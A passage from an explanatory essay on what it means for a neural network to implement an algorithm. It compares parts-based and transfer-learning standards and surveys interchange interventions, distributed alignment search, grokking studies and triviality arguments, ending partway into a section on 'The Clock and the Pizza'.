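# What it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm: internal parts or transfer learning

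## One input-output mapping, two algorithms

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers often explain what such a network or a brain does by naming an algorithm, which is a sequence of operations on representations that turns inputs into outputs. They say that the network or brain implements the algorithm, but they disagree about what must be true of a system for it to do so.

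The disagreement arises even in simple arithmetic. In *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024), the philosopher John Morrison considers a network that turns the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 into the outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add 2, which gives 2x+2, or add 1 and then double the sum, which gives 2(x+1).

| Input | Intermediate value in 2x+2 | Intermediate value in 2(x+1) | Output of both |
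|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The two procedures differ only in the middle columns, and for the input 1 they agree there too. An observer who has only the network's answers sees just the first and last columns, like a teacher whose pupil hasn't shown her working.

### Functions, algorithms and Marr's levels

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are the same function computed in two ways. Computer science has many such cases. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which both turn a given list into the same sorted list. Quicksort picks one item, splits the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats this on each part. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them.

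The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, gave this distinction the form that cognitive scientists still use. He held that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill (the order of the goods should not change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase). The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the school rule of starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr points out that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, though the child uses a brain rather than transistors.

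In these terms, 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are the same at the top level but differ at the middle one. Implementation is the relation between the middle level and the bottom one. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes implementation in the brain as the way neurons and synapses carry out an algorithm's steps, as machine code and processors do in a computer.

A sceptic could say that 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are one algorithm in two notations. This objection is hard to dismiss because, as *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues, no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". The paper's main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The version in most textbooks divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder, so from 48 and 18 it gets 12, then 6, then 0, and answers 6.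 Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which here takes four subtractions. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", although the second is slower and a child who cannot divide could carry it out. The paper concludes that sameness depends on a person's judgment and, more importantly, on the purpose at hand.

Their argument suggests that no single catalogue of algorithms, with a place for each network, could serve every purpose. The question about networks is still meaningful. Saying that a network adds 1 first describes a computation that goes from 4 to 5 to 10, while saying that it doubles first describes one that goes from 4 to 8 to 10. These are different explanations of how the network gets its answers. The parties dispute whether anything inside the network has to correspond to the 5 or the 8.

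### Inside a small network

In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained networks on this function. Each network has one input unit, then three hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, then one output unit. A hidden unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds its own offset. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the number it passes on is called its activation. Each network has 101 adjustable weights and offsets.

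Training sets those numbers. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are wrong. The standard way to correct them is gradient descent, which works out what small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. The simplest possible network has a single weight w and a single offset b, and its output is wx+b. Suppose w starts at 1 and b at 0. For the input 1, the network outputs 1 where the correct output is 4, a squared error of 9. Raising either number would reduce the error, and one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises each by 0.6. The output is now 2.2 and the squared error is 3.24. After many such steps over many inputs, both w and b settle at 2.

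That tiny network appears to implement 2x+2, since one number multiplies and the other gets added. Nobody can identify the algorithm by looking at 101 numbers spread over four sets of connections. Knowing the training procedure doesn't help either, because it penalises wrong outputs and neither algorithm produces any.

Researchers therefore need other ways to examine a trained network, and three of them matter here.

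Fine-tuning is training an already trained network on a new task. For example, a network that has learned 2x+2 might be fine-tuned to output 6, 10, 14 and 18 for the same four inputs. The experimenter can record how fast the error falls.

Decoding means training a simple model to predict a variable from a network's internal activity. An experimenter could record the eight activations in the first hidden layer for a range of inputs, find the weighted sum that best predicts x+1, and test the prediction on held-out inputs. A good result shows that the information is present in the layer. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) distinguish this from the stronger claim that later neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. They say that testing the stronger claim requires manipulating the activity and looking for an effect.

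Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole networks using the distances between each network's responses to different inputs. This avoids having to match individual units, which have no particular counterparts in another network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) point out in *Not all solutions are created equal* that shuffling the units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 produce the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) in a layer of one network, and (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) in a layer of another. The units behave differently, but in both layers neighbouring inputs are a distance of 1 apart and the outer two are a distance of 2 apart, so the layers are alike under RSA.

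### What a network's responses can settle

Many researchers attribute algorithms without any of these tools. On the input-output standard, a network's responses are enough to attribute an algorithm, provided they include responses to new inputs. Morrison finds this approach in machine-learning research on transitive inference (concluding from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C) and on compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. It has also been routine in cognitive science for decades, because psychologists can observe people's behavior far more easily than their neural activity.

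New inputs help such studies distinguish between explanations that fit the original data equally well. Infinitely many functions fit the same four pairs of numbers. For example, 2x+2+(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) gives the same outputs as 2x+2 for 1, 2, 3 and 4 because the added product is zero each time. For the input 5, it gives 36, while 2x+2 gives 12. A network that has memorised the four answers could give anything for 5. Testing the network on 5 can rule out both the longer function and memorisation.

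No test input can distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), because multiplying out the brackets shows that they are equal for every x. Generalisation tests can only distinguish between different functions, and these two expressions define the same function.

Psychologists have long timed behaviour to try to learn more from it. Timing can distinguish mergesort from a version of quicksort that always picks the first item as its dividing point, because that version becomes very slow on a long list that is already in order and mergesort does not. Timing is much less useful for distinguishing mergesort from a quicksort that picks its dividing point at random. It does not help at all in Morrison's example, because a network of this kind carries out the same multiplications and additions whatever the input.

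A system's errors are also evidence of which algorithm it uses, and Marr used them successfully. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for stereo matching, the process by which the visual system pairs up the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. Such experiments also provided the best evidence that their second algorithm was "roughly" the right one. Marr thought the experiments were informative because different algorithms tend to break down in very different ways near the limits of their performance.

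Mental rotation is the standard example of the limits of this kind of evidence. In experiments from Roger Shepard's laboratory, people judging whether two pictured objects had the same shape took longer the further one object was turned from the other. Attneave concluded in 1974 that the mind must rotate a picture-like representation continuously through all the angles in between. Pylyshyn (1979) called this conclusion premature, because one could easily build a model from sentence-like descriptions that would produce the same reaction times. Anderson went further, arguing that behavioural data could not distinguish rival theories of memory representation at all. Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem did not support such a broad conclusion.

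Hayes-Roth seems right about the sweeping claim, since Marr and Poggio did eliminate an algorithm by studying behaviour. But they eliminated only one candidate from an open-ended supply. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues further that processing times, and even people's reports of their own thinking, cannot favour one computational model over another unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. Anyone who accepts this is already relying on facts about the system's internal states.

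A defender of the input-output standard can accept that 2x+2 and 2(x+1) describe the network equally well. On this view, the two are convenient summaries of the same responses, and there is no further fact about which one the network uses. Morrison and colleagues object that we would then learn less from algorithms than we want, because deep differences between algorithms would not correspond to any differences between the networks they describe. How strong this objection is depends on whether networks with the same responses differ in some way that the choice of algorithm would capture.

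### The dilemma

On the parts-based standard, the network implements 2(x+1) only if something inside it corresponds to the step x+1. On the transfer-learning standard, which Morrison proposes, the algorithm it implements depends on how quickly it learns other input-output mappings.

Suppose a network's learning speeds favour 2(x+1), but no search of its activations or weights finds a part that corresponds to x+1. If parts are the ground truth about a network's algorithm, nobody has a reason to believe that this network implements 2(x+1), though a better search might one day supply one. If learning speeds are the ground truth, the network does implement 2(x+1), so a network can implement an algorithm without having parts that match its steps. Morrison and colleagues set out both options. Some philosophers reject the assumption behind both, that networks implement such algorithms at all. They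 think the algorithms of cognitive science, like Ptolemy's earth-centred model of the universe, predict well but get the causes wrong.

The evidence that a network implements an algorithm can be different from what makes that claim true. Litmus paper turning red is good evidence that a liquid is acidic, but the colour of the paper doesn't make the liquid an acid. Learning speed could be evidence of an algorithm in the same way. Someone who thinks a network's internal parts determine which algorithm it implements can therefore still use learning speed as evidence, as long as it usually agrees with what a careful search inside the network finds. It would also be consistent to hold that learning speed makes the claim true and use decoding as an easy but fallible way to check it.

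In his 2024 paper, Morrison treats transfer, the ease of learning new tasks, as "definitive" of implementing an algorithm, so transfer makes it true that a network implements a given algorithm. His later paper with Kriegeskorte and Peters presents transfer mainly as a method for identifying algorithms and leaves open whether it also makes such attributions true. The difference matters most when a search for parts fails. Someone who thinks parts make an attribution true must conclude that either the search was inadequate or the attribution is false, while someone who holds Morrison's 2024 view can accept that the parts do not exist and keep the attribution.

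## The parts-based standard

The best argument for the parts-based standard is that an algorithm explains behaviour because its steps are causes, and a step can only be a cause if something in the system plays its role. Suppose someone says that a network answers 10 because it added 1 to 4 and then doubled the sum. This implies that the network passed through a state representing 5, and that it would have answered 14 if that state had represented 7 instead. If nothing in the network ever represented 5, the explanation includes a step that never happened, however well it predicts the answers.

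Knowing what causes a system's answers also helps us diagnose its faults in a way that a summary of the answers doesn't. Suppose Marr's cash register carries digits from column to column. If the mechanism that carries from the units to the tens jams, some totals will be ten too low, and an engineer will know what to repair. A register that looked up every total in a table could give the same totals while it worked, but it would break in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this point to a general theory of causal explanation. On that theory, explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and being able, at least in principle, to control it.

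Morrison and colleagues count as a part anything one can define mathematically from a network's basic elements, including a point, region, dimension or vector in the space of its possible activity or possible weights. The standard therefore doesn't require a neuron for every step, and failing to find one for x+1 would be only weak evidence that the network has no part for it.

### From matching states to matching organisation

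The simplest account of implementation requires only a match between states. A finite-state automaton, for example, is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving from one to the next. On this account, a physical system implements the automaton if somebody can label the system's states with the automaton's states so that the labels follow one another as the rules require.

Labeling a system's states to match an algorithm's steps is too easy to count as implementation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Anyone can therefore divide seven minutes of its existence into seven stages, label them A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and declare that the rock implements a machine that alternates between two states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects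 that such labels only record what the rock happened to do. A real implementation would also go from A to B in slightly different surroundings, and it would follow the machine's rules if it were put in a state that it never actually enters.

Chalmers then shows that this repair isn't enough. He compares two machines that output 0 for every number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second does an exhaustive calculation to check whether the number is prime before it outputs 0. Nobody would say that a device built to be the first machine implements the second. But suppose the device also has a dial and a memory that records every input. Each history of inputs now leaves it in a distinct state, so we can label that state as the one the prime-tester would have reached by then. The labeled states follow all the prime-tester's rules, including those for inputs that never arrive,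 even though the device never checks whether a number is prime.

Chalmers attributes the problem to treating each state as a single unstructured item. In his replacement, the combinatorial-state automaton, each state consists of several components with their own values, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape or the variables in a program. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical element for each component, and these elements must affect one another as the rules specify for every combination of values. A prime-tester might hold the number under test in one component and the current divisor in another. To implement it, the device with the memory would need two elements that can vary independently and interact in the right way, which a record of past inputs does not provide.

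The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of components grows. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that each take ten values. It has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible states, and to implement it, a system must make the right transition from every one. In short, he says, the causal structure of the system must mirror the formal structure of the computation. He allows that one system can implement many computations at once, as his desktop computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock.

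### The interchange test

Chalmers's definition leaves open how to check whether a trained network implements an algorithm. Causal abstraction provides a test, which Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject judges whether the relation within one pair of objects matches the relation within another. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, or for two different shapes and two different faces, and "no" for two diamonds and two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded. Some researchers have argued that the task requires a symbolic system and that neural networks could not generalise correctly.

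The first step is to write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the variables before it. Here the four inputs A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>4</sub> are each 0 or 1. The variable B<sub>1</sub> is 1 if A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are equal and 0 otherwise, and B<sub>2</sub> is defined the same way for A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub>. The output C is 1 if B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are equal and 0 otherwise.

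Next, the researcher proposes a mapping that assigns each variable in the algorithm a set of units in the network and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value.

The experiment is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations assigned to a variable with those produced by another input, the source. The rest of the network then runs as normal. The researcher makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

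If L is the network, H the algorithm, x an input, I←i an intervention that sets some units to the values i, and τ the translation from network to algorithm, the condition is

τ(L<sub>I←i</sub>(x)) = H<sub>τ(I←i)</sub>(τ(x)).

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that mapping if, for every input and every intervention the mapping covers, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

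Morrison's arithmetic example would make a poor illustration because 2x+2 and 2(x+1) each have a single intermediate value that fully determines the output. Replacing that value with the one from another input produces the other input's answer, whichever algorithm the network implements. The same-or-different circuit works better because it has two intermediate values that an experimenter can change separately.

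### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that passes the test. Its first hidden layer has four units, which compute x<sub>1</sub>−x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>−x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>−x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>4</sub>−x<sub>3</sub>, and replace any negative result with zero. Both units for a pair output 0 if its two inputs are equal, and one outputs 1 and the other 0 if the inputs differ.

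Let d<sub>1</sub> be the sum of the first two units and d<sub>2</sub> the sum of the other two. The second hidden layer computes d<sub>1</sub>−d<sub>2</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>−d<sub>1</sub>, again with negatives replaced by zero, and also passes on d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>. The output unit adds the two differences and subtracts 0.99 times d<sub>1</sub> and 0.99 times d<sub>2</sub>. An output of zero or less means "yes".

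| First pair | Second pair | d<sub>1</sub> | d<sub>2</sub> | Sum at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

The mapping assigns B<sub>1</sub> to the first two units of the first hidden layer and gives it the value 1 when their activations are equal. It treats B<sub>2</sub> and the other two units the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction may leave out detail.

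With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, swapping B<sub>1</sub> in the algorithm changes it from 1 to 0 while B<sub>2</sub> stays at 1, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the network, the base leaves all four units at 0, and the source sets the first two to 1 and 0. Copying those two activations into the base run makes d<sub>1</sub> equal to 1 and leaves d<sub>2</sub> at 0, so the output unit computes 0.01, which also means "no". The algorithm and network also match for every other choice of base and source, because the later layers depend only on d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, and each of these shows only whether a pair differs.

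After the swap, the network answers as if the two members of the first pair differed, although they are the same. This ability to be wrong matters to many philosophers. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that a part represents something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part could misrepresent the thing. Decoding provides evidence about the first condition, and an interchange intervention can test the second.

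Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. Strictly, a network that mishandles one odd input implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake. Yet the algorithm without the mistake may be a better explanation, because it is simpler and lets us describe what the network did as a mistake. Causal abstraction measures how closely an algorithm fits a network, but it doesn't determine how much error is acceptable in a good explanation.

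### Parts as directions

The handcrafted network keeps each variable in its own units, but networks trained by gradient descent usually don't. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows with a tiny example how this can mislead someone searching for the variables.

Their network decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons have the activations

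h<sub>1</sub> = 0.94p − 0.34q and h<sub>2</sub> = 0.34p + 0.94q,

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. It answers "true" if h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network never makes a mistake.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h<sub>1</sub> stands for p and h<sub>2</sub> for q. The base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. In the algorithm, taking the value of p from the source makes both inputs true, so the output should be "true". In the network, h<sub>1</sub> takes the value 0.60 from the source while h<sub>2</sub> stays at 0.94. The sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and fails the test.

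The guess was wrong only about the coordinates, because (h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) is (p, q) turned through 20 degrees. If the researcher turns the pair back, swaps the first coordinate, and then restores the original orientation, h<sub>1</sub> becomes 0.60 and h<sub>2</sub> becomes 1.28. The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The part that stands for p is a direction along which h<sub>1</sub> changes by 0.94 and h<sub>2</sub> by 0.34, so neither neuron stands for p by itself.

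Nobody can guess the right rotation for a large layer, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn it. Their method, distributed alignment search, starts with an algorithm and an arbitrary rotation of a hidden layer. It performs interchange interventions along some of the rotated dimensions, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the two agree as often as possible. The network's weights don't change. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its location in the network.

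They applied the method to a simple network that had learned Premack's task perfectly, and found states for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" with an interchange accuracy of 100%. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the same researchers could not find a mapping that used sets of individual neurons, but they could find one by rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. This is good evidence that a network can learn the algorithm that psychologists had proposed, and that a search of single neurons would have missed it.

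A perfect score does not always show that the network has computed the algorithm's variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They again found 100% agreement, this time with an algorithm that has a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the apparent representation of entailment split into two representations, one for each word. At that location, the network had stored the information it needed to work out the relation but had not yet worked it out. The equality representations in Premack's task did not split in this way.

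Geiger, Harding and Icard build these lessons into their definition, which says that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some permitted redescription of the network. They don't fix which redescriptions to permit, and permitting all of them would make nearly every network implement nearly every algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. That can be too strict. Some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and no rotation would separate the two.

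### The clock inside a transformer

The best-known success began without a proposed algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind current language models, does modular addition. Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 100 plus 20 is 7 modulo 113. They found that the network's method was quite different from that of most people, who would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum reached it. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

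The transformer turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, which give a position on a circle, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round it. It then combines the positions of a and b with the identity

cos(u+v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and the matching identity for sines, which gives the position of a+b. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a+b−c. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

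With only one circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with k = 1 and −0.97 with k = 52. The network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds the scores, so the five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues support this with evidence from weights, activations and interventions. The weights that lead from the last hidden layer to the answers consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five values of k. Along each direction, the corresponding cosine or sine for a+b explains 93% to 98% of the variation in the layer's activity. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, whereas removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance. The network therefore contains counterparts to the sine and cosine steps, and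 its answers depend on them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which changing the training settings led networks to do the same task by qualitatively different mechanisms. Still, networks with different architectures can use circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with images.

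Modular multiplication long looked like a failure for this approach, because researchers who analysed networks trained on it saw a confusing spread over all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used coordinates suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. When the analysis uses these exponents as coordinates, a few frequencies stand out again, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

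This is the 20-degree mistake on a larger scale. When a search fails, defenders of the parts-based standard can reasonably reply that the parts may exist in coordinates nobody has tried. But someone who gives this reply after every failed search will never have to admit that a network lacks the parts, so the reply is convincing only when, as here, somebody later finds them.

### A compass in the fly brain

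Morrison and colleagues also list successes in neuroscience, including sound localisation in owls and chickens and the circuit that tracks heading in flies. Theorists had proposed that a brain could track heading with a ring attractor, a ring of neurons with a single bump of activity whose position represents the direction the animal faces. The bump moves round the ring as the animal turns. Nearby neurons excite one another and inhibition spreads across the whole ring, so only one bump survives.

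Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, observed the bump by imaging neural activity in tethered flies. They also used light to create an artificial bump at another position. The original bump disappeared, while the new one persisted and moved naturally. This comes close to an interchange intervention, since the experimenters set the heading variable to a value they chose and checked that the next steps followed. It shows that the parts-based standard can work in a brain, at least for a variable that the anatomy lays out in a ring.

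### Language models and the "handful of circuits"

Morrison complained in 2024 that research of this kind had given insight into only "a handful of circuits on a handful of tasks in a handful of networks". Studying small networks that do arithmetic does little to address this complaint, but studying language models might.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended distributed alignment search to the language model Alpaca. The original method needed a manual search to determine how many dimensions a variable occupies, but the new version learns this along with the rotation. One task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers. In 2025, Huang and colleagues followed up by asking what happens when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving the price in Turkish lira. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, locating the causal variables helped to predict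 whether a model would get the new version right. Roughly, models succeeded when they fitted the new input into the algorithm they already had. This matters more than another high interchange score because the parts predicted behaviour outside the cases that the researchers had used to find them.

In "What did she eat?", "what" is the object of "eat", although it comes at the start of the sentence. Linguists group such questions with relative clauses and several other constructions. *Causal interventions reveal shared structure across English filler–gap constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) used interchange interventions and found that language models process these constructions in similar ways internally.

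Geiger, Harding and Icard list further studies of language models that cover abstract reasoning, sentiment, factual recall, game playing, judgments of truth, and the binding of properties to entities. That is more than "a handful of tasks", but Morrison's complaint holds up better as a point about how much of a network the research explains. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) judge that most research still deals with only parts of reverse-engineering a network, such as locating one feature or circuit.

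The successes are also a biased sample. Geiger, Wu and colleagues chose tasks with obvious algorithmic solutions, and any search that starts from a proposed algorithm needs a plausible one. Finding parts in such cases proves that trained networks can have them, but it is much weaker evidence of how often networks have them on tasks with no obvious algorithm.

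## Whether internal parts single out one algorithm

Finding parts of a network that match an algorithm identifies the network's algorithm only if no parts of the same network match a rival. Philosophers doubted that physical systems meet this condition long before transformers existed. Putnam's rock was one reason. John Searle gave another in 1992, when he claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, because a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the program's structure. Philosophers call these triviality arguments. If these arguments succeed, a network does implement 2(x+1), but only in the same sense as the wall does.

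Chalmers's demand for separate components that respond correctly to every change seemed to block such arguments. But causal abstraction relaxes that demand by letting researchers redescribe a network's activity before looking for the components. A rotation is a mild redescription, but problems arise when researchers may use any redescription they like.

### What an unrestricted mapping can do

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of a redescription that seems to go too far. In the algorithm for Premack's same-or-different task, B<sub>1</sub> records whether the first two objects match, and B<sub>2</sub> records whether the last two match. The circuit in their example has two internal units, D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>. D<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the first two objects match. D<sub>2</sub> computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D<sub>2</sub>.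 No unit records whether the last two objects match, and D<sub>1</sub> has no effect on the output.

Yet the circuit passes the test if we define B<sub>1</sub> as D<sub>1</sub>, and B<sub>2</sub> as 1 when D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> are equal and 0 when they aren't. Suppose both pairs match, so all four values are 1. In the algorithm, changing B<sub>1</sub> to 0 while B<sub>2</sub> stays at 1 turns the answer from "yes" to "no". To make that change in the circuit, the experimenter sets D<sub>1</sub> to 0 and must also set D<sub>2</sub> to 0 to keep B<sub>2</sub> at 1. The output copies D<sub>2</sub>, so the answer becomes "no", as in the algorithm, but only because the experimenter wrote that answer directly into D<sub>2</sub>.

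Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that redescriptions of this kind exist very widely. If the mapping may redescribe each layer in any one-to-one way, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that does the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as sentences and digital images do.
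- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables into its layers in the right order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, a mapping can label that pattern with whatever values the algorithm would have reached on that input. If each output also has some pattern that leads to it, the mapping can send any altered set of values to a pattern that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Chalmers's device with a dial and a memory worked in much the same way, because a complete record of the input can be mapped to the result of any calculation on it.

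The assumption about information does not hold in the hand-built network for Premack's task, because the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) both leave its first hidden layer at zero. The identity of the objects is lost at that layer, so no mapping could find an algorithm there that still needs it. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all their inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored.

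### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such mappings, because a proof that a mapping exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. They compared three kinds. The first used the neurons unchanged, the second allowed only linear redescriptions of their activity, such as rotations, and the third used a separate, reversible neural network to redescribe the activity non-linearly.

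In a trained three-layer network on Premack's task, linear mappings matched the usual algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the equality variables belong to the earlier layers. With non-linear mappings, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings reached over 80% agreement even on untrained networks with random weights.

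Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet non-linear mappings achieved 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot complete these sentences, so the mappings cannot have found an algorithm that it uses to complete them. Most likely, the mappings themselves had learned to do the task.

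This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task correctly. But the experiments fell short of the theorem on a third algorithm for Premack's task, which copies the first object and does everything else in one later step. No mapping got it above about 50%, roughly chance. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings were too weak. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of finding the mappings as a sign of how contrived they are. That is consistent with the results for the copying algorithm, but mappings for the algorithm with two equality variables were easy to find.

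### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem also arises without elaborate mappings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trains a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three units each, so that it can be searched exhaustively.

They applied the interchange test to two algorithms. The first checks whether at least one of the inputs A and B is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. The second checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

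| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms passed, although they have different intermediate values. The search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The researchers also worked in the other direction, deleting units and connections, and found 85 remnants that still compute XOR perfectly. They then gave each unit in a remnant a logic gate that fitted its activity. There were 45,543 ways to do this, an average of about 536 per remnant.

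These totals exaggerate the disagreement over algorithms, because the paper counts one algorithm in two places as two explanations. The location doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network implements. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so an experimenter has few different states to swap. Even so, two algorithms with different steps both got perfect scores on one network.

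As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings per network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. The number of perfect mappings fell as a network of fixed size had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four. The researchers had expected this because a network with more tasks has to use its units more efficiently. The drop suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from giving a network very little to learn.

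### The Clock and the Pizza

In other cases, examining a network's internal parts distinguishes algorithms that give the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One kind was standard. In the other, they disabled the attention mechanism, which normally adjusts how much each input contributes, so that both inputs always counted equally. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

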